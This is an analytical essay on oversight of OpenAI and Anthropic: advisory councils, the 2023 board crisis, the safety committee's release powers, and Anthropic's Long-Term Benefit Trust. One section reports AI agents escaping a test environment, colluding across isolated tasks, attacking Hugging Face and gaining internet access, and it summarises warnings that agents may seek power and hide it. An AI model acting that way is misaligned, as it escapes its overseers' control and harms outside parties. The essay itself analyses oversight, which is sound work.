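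The public learned of the council's unanimous objection from a newspaper. If nobody had talked to the Journal, OpenAI could have launched adult mode and truthfully told parents that it had a council of experts on well-being. The members could have objected publicly, but they would have risked losing access to a company whose other products they were helping to improve.

OpenAI has been more open about advice on its own structure. In April 2025 it appointed a commission to advise on its nonprofit arm. The members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a large health foundation who later joined the Expert Council. At the time, OpenAI needed the California attorney general's approval to restructure, and Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the commission could help it "shore up credibility". The commission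 published its report that July. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*, it concluded that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that the nonprofit should stay in control.

The advice was independent-minded, and an official with legal power over the outcome could read it. But it was easier for OpenAI to accept than it looks, because the company had already announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. The board's report was still modestly useful, because it made it harder for OpenAI to go back on that promise.

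### The Mission Advisory Council

Much less is publicly known about another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council and two better-known bodies, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote to all three "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

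The letter is good evidence that the council existed and that well-placed employees thought it mattered, but weak evidence of what the council could do, because Korbak and colleagues did not name its members, say who had appointed them or describe any decision it had made.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) refers to the letter's recipients collectively as OpenAI's "safety leadership", which could suggest a group of senior insiders rather than an outside board. The council's name suggests that it gives advice, and nothing in the letter indicates that the council can block a release.

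The researchers asked the three bodies to hold OpenAI to its promise of access for outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let safety staff speak freely with outside experts. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and had dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. The reply NPR reports came from the company and an unnamed research leader. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI followed any advice the Mission Advisory Council may have given it about the letter.

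## The power to stop a release: OpenAI's board and its safety committee

A company's board of directors can overrule or dismiss its managers, while an advisory board has to persuade them. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and the nonprofit's board governed both. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Investors were entitled to a limited share of future profits but had no vote. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. OpenAI had told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

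Two of the six directors, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ran the business. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

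Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined, including Bret Taylor as chair.

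The directors could legally have refused to give way, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them. But the company might then have had hardly any staff. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman but little effective power, because most of them lost their seats as a result of using it.

### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the board lost because too much money was at stake. Employees stood to gain a lot from the share sale, and they knew Microsoft would hire them if they left. Microsoft also supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models. The charter gave neither the employees nor Microsoft a vote, but the company couldn't run without them. On this view, almost any board that threatened so much wealth would have lost.

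The other explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, and they had no permanent successor ready. Mira Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, soon sided with Altman. The employees complained in their letter that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations, but Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct.

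The directors kept their plan secret because, Toner said in 2024, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. She also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the fear of being undermined doesn't explain why the directors stayed silent after the vote, when Altman already knew. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the jury heard testimony from a director who had voted for the dismissal. Piedmont Exedra reports that this testimony, like that of two other witnesses that day, suggested the company wasn't properly fulfilling its mission. The board had given no such account to staff deciding whether to sign the letter in 2023.

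Both explanations are probably partly right. A detailed statement on the Friday might have kept some of the 700 employees from signing, but they would still have had a financial interest in Altman's return. The directors could control their own preparation but not the share sale.

The board was also divided before the dismissal. Brockman testified at the same trial that he had supported removing Toner from the board, and had wanted D'Angelo to leave or partly recuse himself after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. An overseer whose colleagues want them to leave the board has to consider how long the current majority will last.

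A board too weak to dismiss a popular chief executive may still be able to hold back a model, because a delay requires less of the staff. Engineers have to accept a new leader for a dismissal to succeed, but they only have to wait if the board delays a release by a month.

### The committee's move to independent leadership

In May 2024 OpenAI's new board created a Safety and Security Committee. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's team on controlling highly capable AI, had just left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI (2024) named Taylor as chair and Altman, D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman as the other members. The committee would advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions.

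The committee thus began as an advisory body, and Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Fortune (2024) suggested that his role might attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. Altman could hardly give an independent opinion on his own decisions, and his presence could make other members or staff less willing to criticise them.

The retired general Paul Nakasone joined the committee in June. In August OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models safe and robust. In September Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Kolter became chair. OpenAI also announced that the committee could delay a release until the company dealt with any safety concerns.

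This was an improvement, since the person who decided on releases no longer sat on the body that reviewed them. But the other members were still directors of OpenAI. The board had given the committee its powers by resolution and could presumably have revoked them the same way.

### What the attorneys general secured

That changed somewhat in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had spent a year reviewing the plan. They agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

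The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains the fullest description of the committee's position. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching terms. Together they provide for the following:

| Subject | What the committee or its chair may do | What remains unclear or unprotected |
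|---|---|---|
| Releases | Require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | How many members must agree |
| Other company actions on safety and security | Use an "effective approval right" that the company grants by contract | OpenAI hasn't published the contract or its definition of "safety and security" |
| Information | The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety | Managers still decide what reaches the company's directors |
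| Changes to the committee's authority | The nonprofit must give California advance notice of material changes | California's terms require no such notice when members change |

The first power is broad. The committee can hold back a model that its members distrust, even if the model passes every test. They don't have to prove that it breaks a rule, which matters because OpenAI writes the rules.

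The committee's power over training is less certain. The agreements let it oversee model development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure they name is halting a release. The approval right might cover a decision to start or continue a training run, depending on how the contract defines safety and security. The worst known incident at OpenAI in 2026 involved models the company had not yet released.

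On safety and security matters, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. This duty rules out delaying a safety measure just to please investors. But the mission is so broad that it leaves a lot to the directors' judgement. A director could still argue, for example, that an early release serves the mission because it keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals.

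Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements also made those powers harder to remove. California and OpenAI must both consent in writing before the memorandum can end, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it. The directors of 2023 had no comparable agreement with a public official. The memorandum sets up regular meetings between the attorney general's office and senior company staff or members of a different nonprofit committee, the Mission & Strategy Committee, but it guarantees no separate meetings for members of the safety committee.

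The campaign group Not For Private Gain had opposed OpenAI's original plan to end the nonprofit's control. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the eventual restructuring a substantial improvement on that plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

### Who controls the members' seats

Neither agreement sets out who appoints or removes the committee's members. The nonprofit's board would normally choose them, because the committee is part of that board, and the board also chooses its own directors. Both agreements named Kolter as the first chair but did not guarantee him a minimum term. Later chairs must also stay off the company's board, but the nonprofit's directors can otherwise pick anyone.

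Most of those directors also govern the company. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed ten directors of the nonprofit, including Altman and Taylor, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that month, so two of the eleven directors sat only on the nonprofit's board. If every director votes and a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need support from four of their nine colleagues to win a vote on that board.

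The nonprofit also alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. An independent nonprofit board could use this power to replace company directors who ignored safety. But the two boards overlap so much that a majority to remove a company director would have to include people who serve with that director on the company's board.

Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo, who sits on the safety committee, runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, D'Angelo and Altman also held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip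 company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

These ties are a good reason for members to recuse themselves from some decisions, but they don't predict every vote. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 even though Quora already did business in the same market. He is the only director who took part in that vote and still has a seat.

The co-option ratio is of little use at a company that Altman helped to found, so we count from his reinstatement instead. Nine of the eleven nonprofit directors joined as part of that deal or afterwards, a ratio of about 0.82. Nearly all of them accepted a seat knowing what had happened to the directors who voted against Altman, though he did not necessarily choose them.

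Even Kolter and Christiano have an institution to protect, the Foundation, whose stake in the company was worth roughly $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion minimum it had planned to spend the following year. The directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, but a director who wants the Foundation to cure diseases may still find such a loss hard to ignore.

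### How a model reaches the committee

By the time the committee reviews a model, OpenAI's managers have usually decided what they want to do with it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, describes an earlier review by the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The process has four main steps:

1. Staff test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group.
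2. The group decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability. If so, it examines the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger protection.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can reject the group's recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

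The advisory group cannot stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them and chooses the chair. The framework also allows leadership to decide without the group, so that members can't "filibuster" a release by refusing to finish their review. This rule has a fair purpose, since a group that never reported could otherwise block a model without giving a reason. But leadership can also use it to skip a review it expects to go badly.

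The safety committee's information is therefore less independent than its powers. Kolter's committee can reject a decision the advisory group supported, but it probably relies heavily on the group's account of the tests. If the group's members soften a warning because they want another term, the committee may approve a model it would otherwise have stopped. The committee could ask for the raw results, but its members have other jobs and need someone else to read the data. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

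The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. It gives the board the power to reverse a decision, whereas the later agreements let the committee itself halt a release. It also has the committee review a decision after management makes it, while an approval right ought to mean that the company waits for the committee. The agreements are the better guide to the committee's current authority, but staff who follow the framework could reasonably think management has already settled the matter.

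In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the company also relies on the advisory group's recommendations when it justifies accepting a risk. OpenAI can face penalties under California law if it violates the framework. Not For Private Gain complains that it is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, whereas the older policy also covers powerful models that only OpenAI's staff use.

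### Two formal delays

The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee is not publicly known to have refused a release outright.

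Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that the committee's power works in practice as well as on paper. The committee used the power, the company complied, and Kolter kept his seat. The testimony also helped OpenAI defend itself against the claim that it had abandoned its charitable mission, but Kolter gave it under oath and described specific events.

The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew which two models the committee delayed, for how long, what changed before their release, and how many models it reviewed in total. If it reviewed 12, it formally delayed about 17% of them, and if it reviewed 50, only 4%. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee, or that it asked only for delays they were happy to accept. Accepting a six-month delay while a rival took OpenAI's customers would be much stronger evidence of the committee's effective power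 than accepting a three-day wait for a missing test.

### The Hugging Face attack and the August pause

The models that broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in development, so nobody had asked the committee to approve a release. Managers and engineers made the important decisions, and they had several chances to stop.

According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers and copying private software. OpenAI realised its own models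 were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

We don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, its power to stop a release was no help, because it had no reason to act until the damage was done. If someone did tell it, the public should know whether it asked for a halt. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. That is a sensible job for it, but the investigation should also cover the committee's own conduct.

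凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted on 10 September that Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the recent run of incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position. He may have had good reasons, since a person overseeing an investigation shouldn't announce its findings early, and California's attorney general was also investigating. But the committee could have published the dates when it learned of each incident without helping attackers.

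The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to deploy, put its largest training run on hold, and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. The pauses and the monitoring were expensive, so they are hard to dismiss as publicity.

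The company presented the pause as its own decision, and nothing public shows whether the committee asked for it. This matters for judging the committee because managers would have needed its agreement to end a pause it had ordered, but could end their own pause without it.

### Astra and the unwritten rules

That summer OpenAI was preparing to release another model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

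Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it by mid-August.

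By the time OpenAI released Astra in early September, it had described protections such as isolated test environments, stronger encryption and extra monitoring, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards. Not For Private Gain replies that the company improvised them when it needed them, although the framework had promised to set the standard in advance. The critics have the stronger argument, because a company that writes the standard while preparing a release can choose one that the model already meets.

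According to the Chinese report, the safety committee had the final say on Astra's release. If so, it presumably judged the protections good enough. Its members may have been right, and they had seen evidence that outsiders hadn't. But they had no finished standard to hold the company to, which made a refusal harder to justify.

### The second pause and the November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a second pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. The company stopped after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This pause came within weeks of the first, so the August repairs had evidently not solved the whole problem.

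On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter principle, under which developers would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star" and conceded that an AI company would struggle to make its cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

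It also rebuilt its model training environment with no live connection to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then used its strongest models to attack the environment's barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated.

The November rules brought these changes together. A central system can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Under such rules, the company would have had to review the models' safety before its employees relied on them, not just when it wanted to sell them.

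The reviews are only as independent as the people who can fail a model. If managers write the safety case, judge it and decide whether to order a halt, the new rules mainly strengthen managers' control over the models. The rules would improve oversight more if the committee had to approve each move and could order a halt itself. The approval right in the 2025 agreements may already allow this, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract. Outside assessors working inside OpenAI can now appeal to the committee over disputes about access or redactions.

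The committee's rights could also be at risk if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that those rights would remain in place after the sale. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its power to appoint the company's directors, which would give officials a little time to object.

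### Paul Christiano's seat

Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee on 9 September 2026, between the two pauses. From 2017 to 2021 he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he joined the board, he was also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models.

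Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The OpenAI Foundation announced instead that he would be a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore hear what the company's directors discuss without owing its shareholders a director's duties.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he accepted because he believed AI might soon automate AI research, which could produce systems far more capable than people within months. He also believed that developers were training agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they were doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned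 that these were rough personal estimates.

He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

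The *OpenAI Report Card* is less hopeful and calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum. It says the timing looks like a public relations move. Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline, amid an uproar over the Hugging Face attack.

The timing does suggest that OpenAI wanted the credit. It also met the condition with as little change as possible. California's memorandum calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could have meant someone giving up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI instead added an eleventh director, so everyone on the company's board could stay. The critics accept that this met the requirement.

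But OpenAI gave a vote to Christiano, who had just told the public that it was not on track to manage a potentially catastrophic risk. A company that only wanted a reassuring name could have chosen someone less alarming. In Selznick's formal co-optation, outsiders get a seat without power, whereas Christiano has some power. If the committee still has its earlier members, it now has five, of whom D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board. Assuming a simple majority decides, Christiano and Kolter need one more vote to halt a release. When Kolter was the only member from outside the company's board, the committee had four members and he needed two more votes.

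The appointment also had a drawback outside OpenAI. The Foundation noted that Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal presumably applies to his government job, and it is the right way to handle the conflict. But it means that the agency testing models from OpenAI and its rivals lost one of its best-qualified people for that work. He will have to influence the committee's decisions quite a lot to make up for that loss.

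## The power to choose directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust three years before he joined OpenAI's board. The Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors who supervise Anthropic's managers but, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, can't halt a release itself. Under rules that Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing in November 2026, the Trust may need someone else's agreement to fill one of those four seats.

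### The 2023 design

Anthropic explained in 2023 that it wanted a majority of its directors to answer to someone besides investors, because it expected AI to affect many people who would never deal with the company. In an ordinary corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' returns first. A public benefit corporation allows its directors to weigh the public interest too, but the public can't make them do so.

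Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had helped to design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, gave the legal details that October in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but this one is a "purpose trust", which pursues a stated aim. Its aim matches the company's own, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove directors.

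The five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Sitting trustees elect new ones themselves, though they must consult the company's directors and chief executive.

Because the trustees choose their own successors, the company can't easily fill the Trust with friendly people. But trustees may well choose people who think as they do, so the company's choice of the first trustees could influence the Trust for a long time. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). One-year terms let trustees replace a colleague who neglects the work, but could also be used to remove one who keeps objecting.

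The trustees have better access to information than most advisory boards. According to Morley and colleagues, they can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the Trust before taking certain steps that could significantly change the business.

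### A majority that lasted about a month

The Trust was slow to fill its seats. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years at the latest. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, cites a Vox report that the Trust would elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, and criticizes Anthropic for never having said whether this happened.

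The Trust's first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined in early 2026. Anthropic then listed six directors, three of whom the Trust had chosen. In April the Trust added Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, giving its choices a majority of four of the seven seats, well within the four-year limit.

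Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The Trust's three directors would therefore have lost a vote against the other three.

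The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by naming a seventh director. They may have had trouble finding a good one, since few people can serve on the board of a company about to go public. But if a dispute over safety had come up that summer, the Trust would have faced it without the majority Anthropic had promised.

### Shares and committees after the listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with regulators in October, sets out five classes of stock:

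| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of four directors |
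| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |

General matters include the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, so the founders can fill those seats whatever other shareholders want. They can't use their 50.1% to elect the Trust's four directors, because the Trust fills those seats through a separate vote.

The founders hold their power through a single Class F share, which Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more stock. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that if most of them can't agree, the share follows the split among Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share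 has no expiry date.

Because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some of the usual requirements, including an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the chief executive's sister and chairs the board.

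The board also has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and the Trust chose both, so the committee starts out fairly independent. Its powers are less certain. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

### The designated seat

The Trust's majority depends on a seat that it doesn't fully control. One of the Trust's four directors is the "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report on the filing. If the trustees choose someone for this seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

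The rule was still in the final prospectus. Zinner, who read it after the listing, describes four seats elected by the Trust, "with an additional approval requirement for one seat". According to the first page of the October filing, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which also suggests an exception.

The Trust alone therefore controls three of seven seats, and the founders control another three. To fill the seventh, the Trust needs the agreement of either the nominating committee or the employees. The founders can't fill that seat themselves, but they may be able to help block the Trust's candidate.

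If the committee and the employees both reject a candidate and the seat stays empty, the board splits three to three. If Anthropic has kept the tie-break rule from its earlier charter, the chief executive then decides. If they reject a removal, the director stays on.

There is a reasonable case for giving employees this vote. Without it, five people who choose their own successors could take control of one of the world's most valuable companies, and nobody could object. Employees know the business, and many joined because of its mission. OpenAI's board found in 2023 that it couldn't govern against nearly all of its staff, even though they had no formal vote. A vote on one director is much less destructive than 700 people threatening to resign. 凤凰网 relays the observation that Anthropic seems to have written this employee power into its rules.

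But employees depend on the managers whom the directors supervise, and many employees own shares. A vote would probably happen only when the Trust wanted a change that someone on the board opposed, perhaps over a delay that would lower the share price. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That conclusion is too broad if the rule covers only one seat, but whether the Trust has a majority depends on that seat.

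Anthropic's president sits on the nominating committee, which makes the problem worse because she can help decide who supervises her. Other members may outvote her, or she may abstain, but a rule that kept executives out of this decision would be safer.

Outsiders have also had to judge the Trust without its main documents. According to loops, by early October Anthropic had published neither the Trust Agreement nor a separate Voting Agreement that might bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still referred to undisclosed provisions on 22 October. The filing four days later answered some questions about the Trust's powers, but not how the trustees use them. The Trust doesn't have to make public filings, so we don't know what information it has requested,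 what advice it has given or whether it has ever threatened to remove a director.

### How shareholders could change or end the Trust

The 2023 documents allowed three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders. They could also agree one with the company's directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, but Anthropic didn't publish the figure.

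The 2024 essay concentrated on the third route. It argued that nobody could judge the Trust's strength without knowing how many votes were needed to override it, and that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might already hold a large fraction of the shares. Shareholders might never need to hold the vote, because trustees who feared losing their powers could avoid upsetting them. The essay also argued that the secrecy was a bad sign, because publishing the percentage would do Anthropic little harm unless it was embarrassing. It didn't argue that the Trust should have unlimited power.

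Morley and colleagues had already given the main defence of the shareholder override, which they call a "failsafe". They argued that nobody had tried a structure like this at an AI company, and that a mistake only the trustees could correct might become permanent. Anthropic likewise called the Trust an experiment that it wasn't ready to recommend to others. These are good reasons to have an override while the Trust is new, but they don't explain why the company kept the threshold secret.

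The essay also raises a concern about another clause, which lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the Trust Agreement. A purpose trust has no individual beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, so someone else has to be able to, which makes the clause less worrying. Still, it gives that right to the company and its investors, not to the public the Trust is meant to benefit.

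The threshold for ending the Trust is now known. According to 凤凰网, the Trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it withdraws with the board's approval. If every share votes, holders of just over 15% can block the vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, by Zinner's figures, but their Class N shares have no vote on general matters. There is therefore much less reason than in 2024 to worry that these two investors could abolish the Trust.

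The founders matter more. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. A vote to end the Trust would be very hard to win against them, especially since non-voting shares don't count. They may be glad to protect the Trust because they set it up, but they also run the company it is supposed to check.

The essay complained more broadly that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The Trust has since elected directors and has much stronger protection from abolition. But it has never publicly opposed the founders, so its actual power against them is untested.

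### Whether the trustees can judge AI safety

Only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains from the original five trustees. He chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was vacant at the time of the listing.

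In its filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". None of the four current trustees built a career in AI safety research, whereas Christiano had done so by the time he joined. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic can answer that the trustees choose directors and advise the company's leaders, so they need to judge people and institutions more often than they need to read test results. When the Trust appointed the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that it needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Bernanke has managed a financial crisis, and Stubbs has run large scientific projects and advises the US government on defence technology. The trustees could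 also ask for technical help, because they have a right to resources as well as information.

The answer is only partly convincing. A trustee who can't assess a technical warning has to decide whom to believe, and the best-informed people nearby usually work for Anthropic. The safety and risk committee has the same problem. Narasimhan has spent years in an industry where companies must test drugs before selling them, and Liddell has served at the White House, but neither is an AI researcher. If trustees and directors both lack the expertise, they could miss a mistake by Anthropic's staff without having been co-opted. Appointing a technical specialist to the fifth seat would help a good deal.

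Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company beforehand, and someone with his record had plenty of other choices. But a trustee with no shares can still hope for a well-paid job at the company, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Making former trustees wait a year or two before joining Anthropic would weaken this incentive.

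### How the Trust could affect one release

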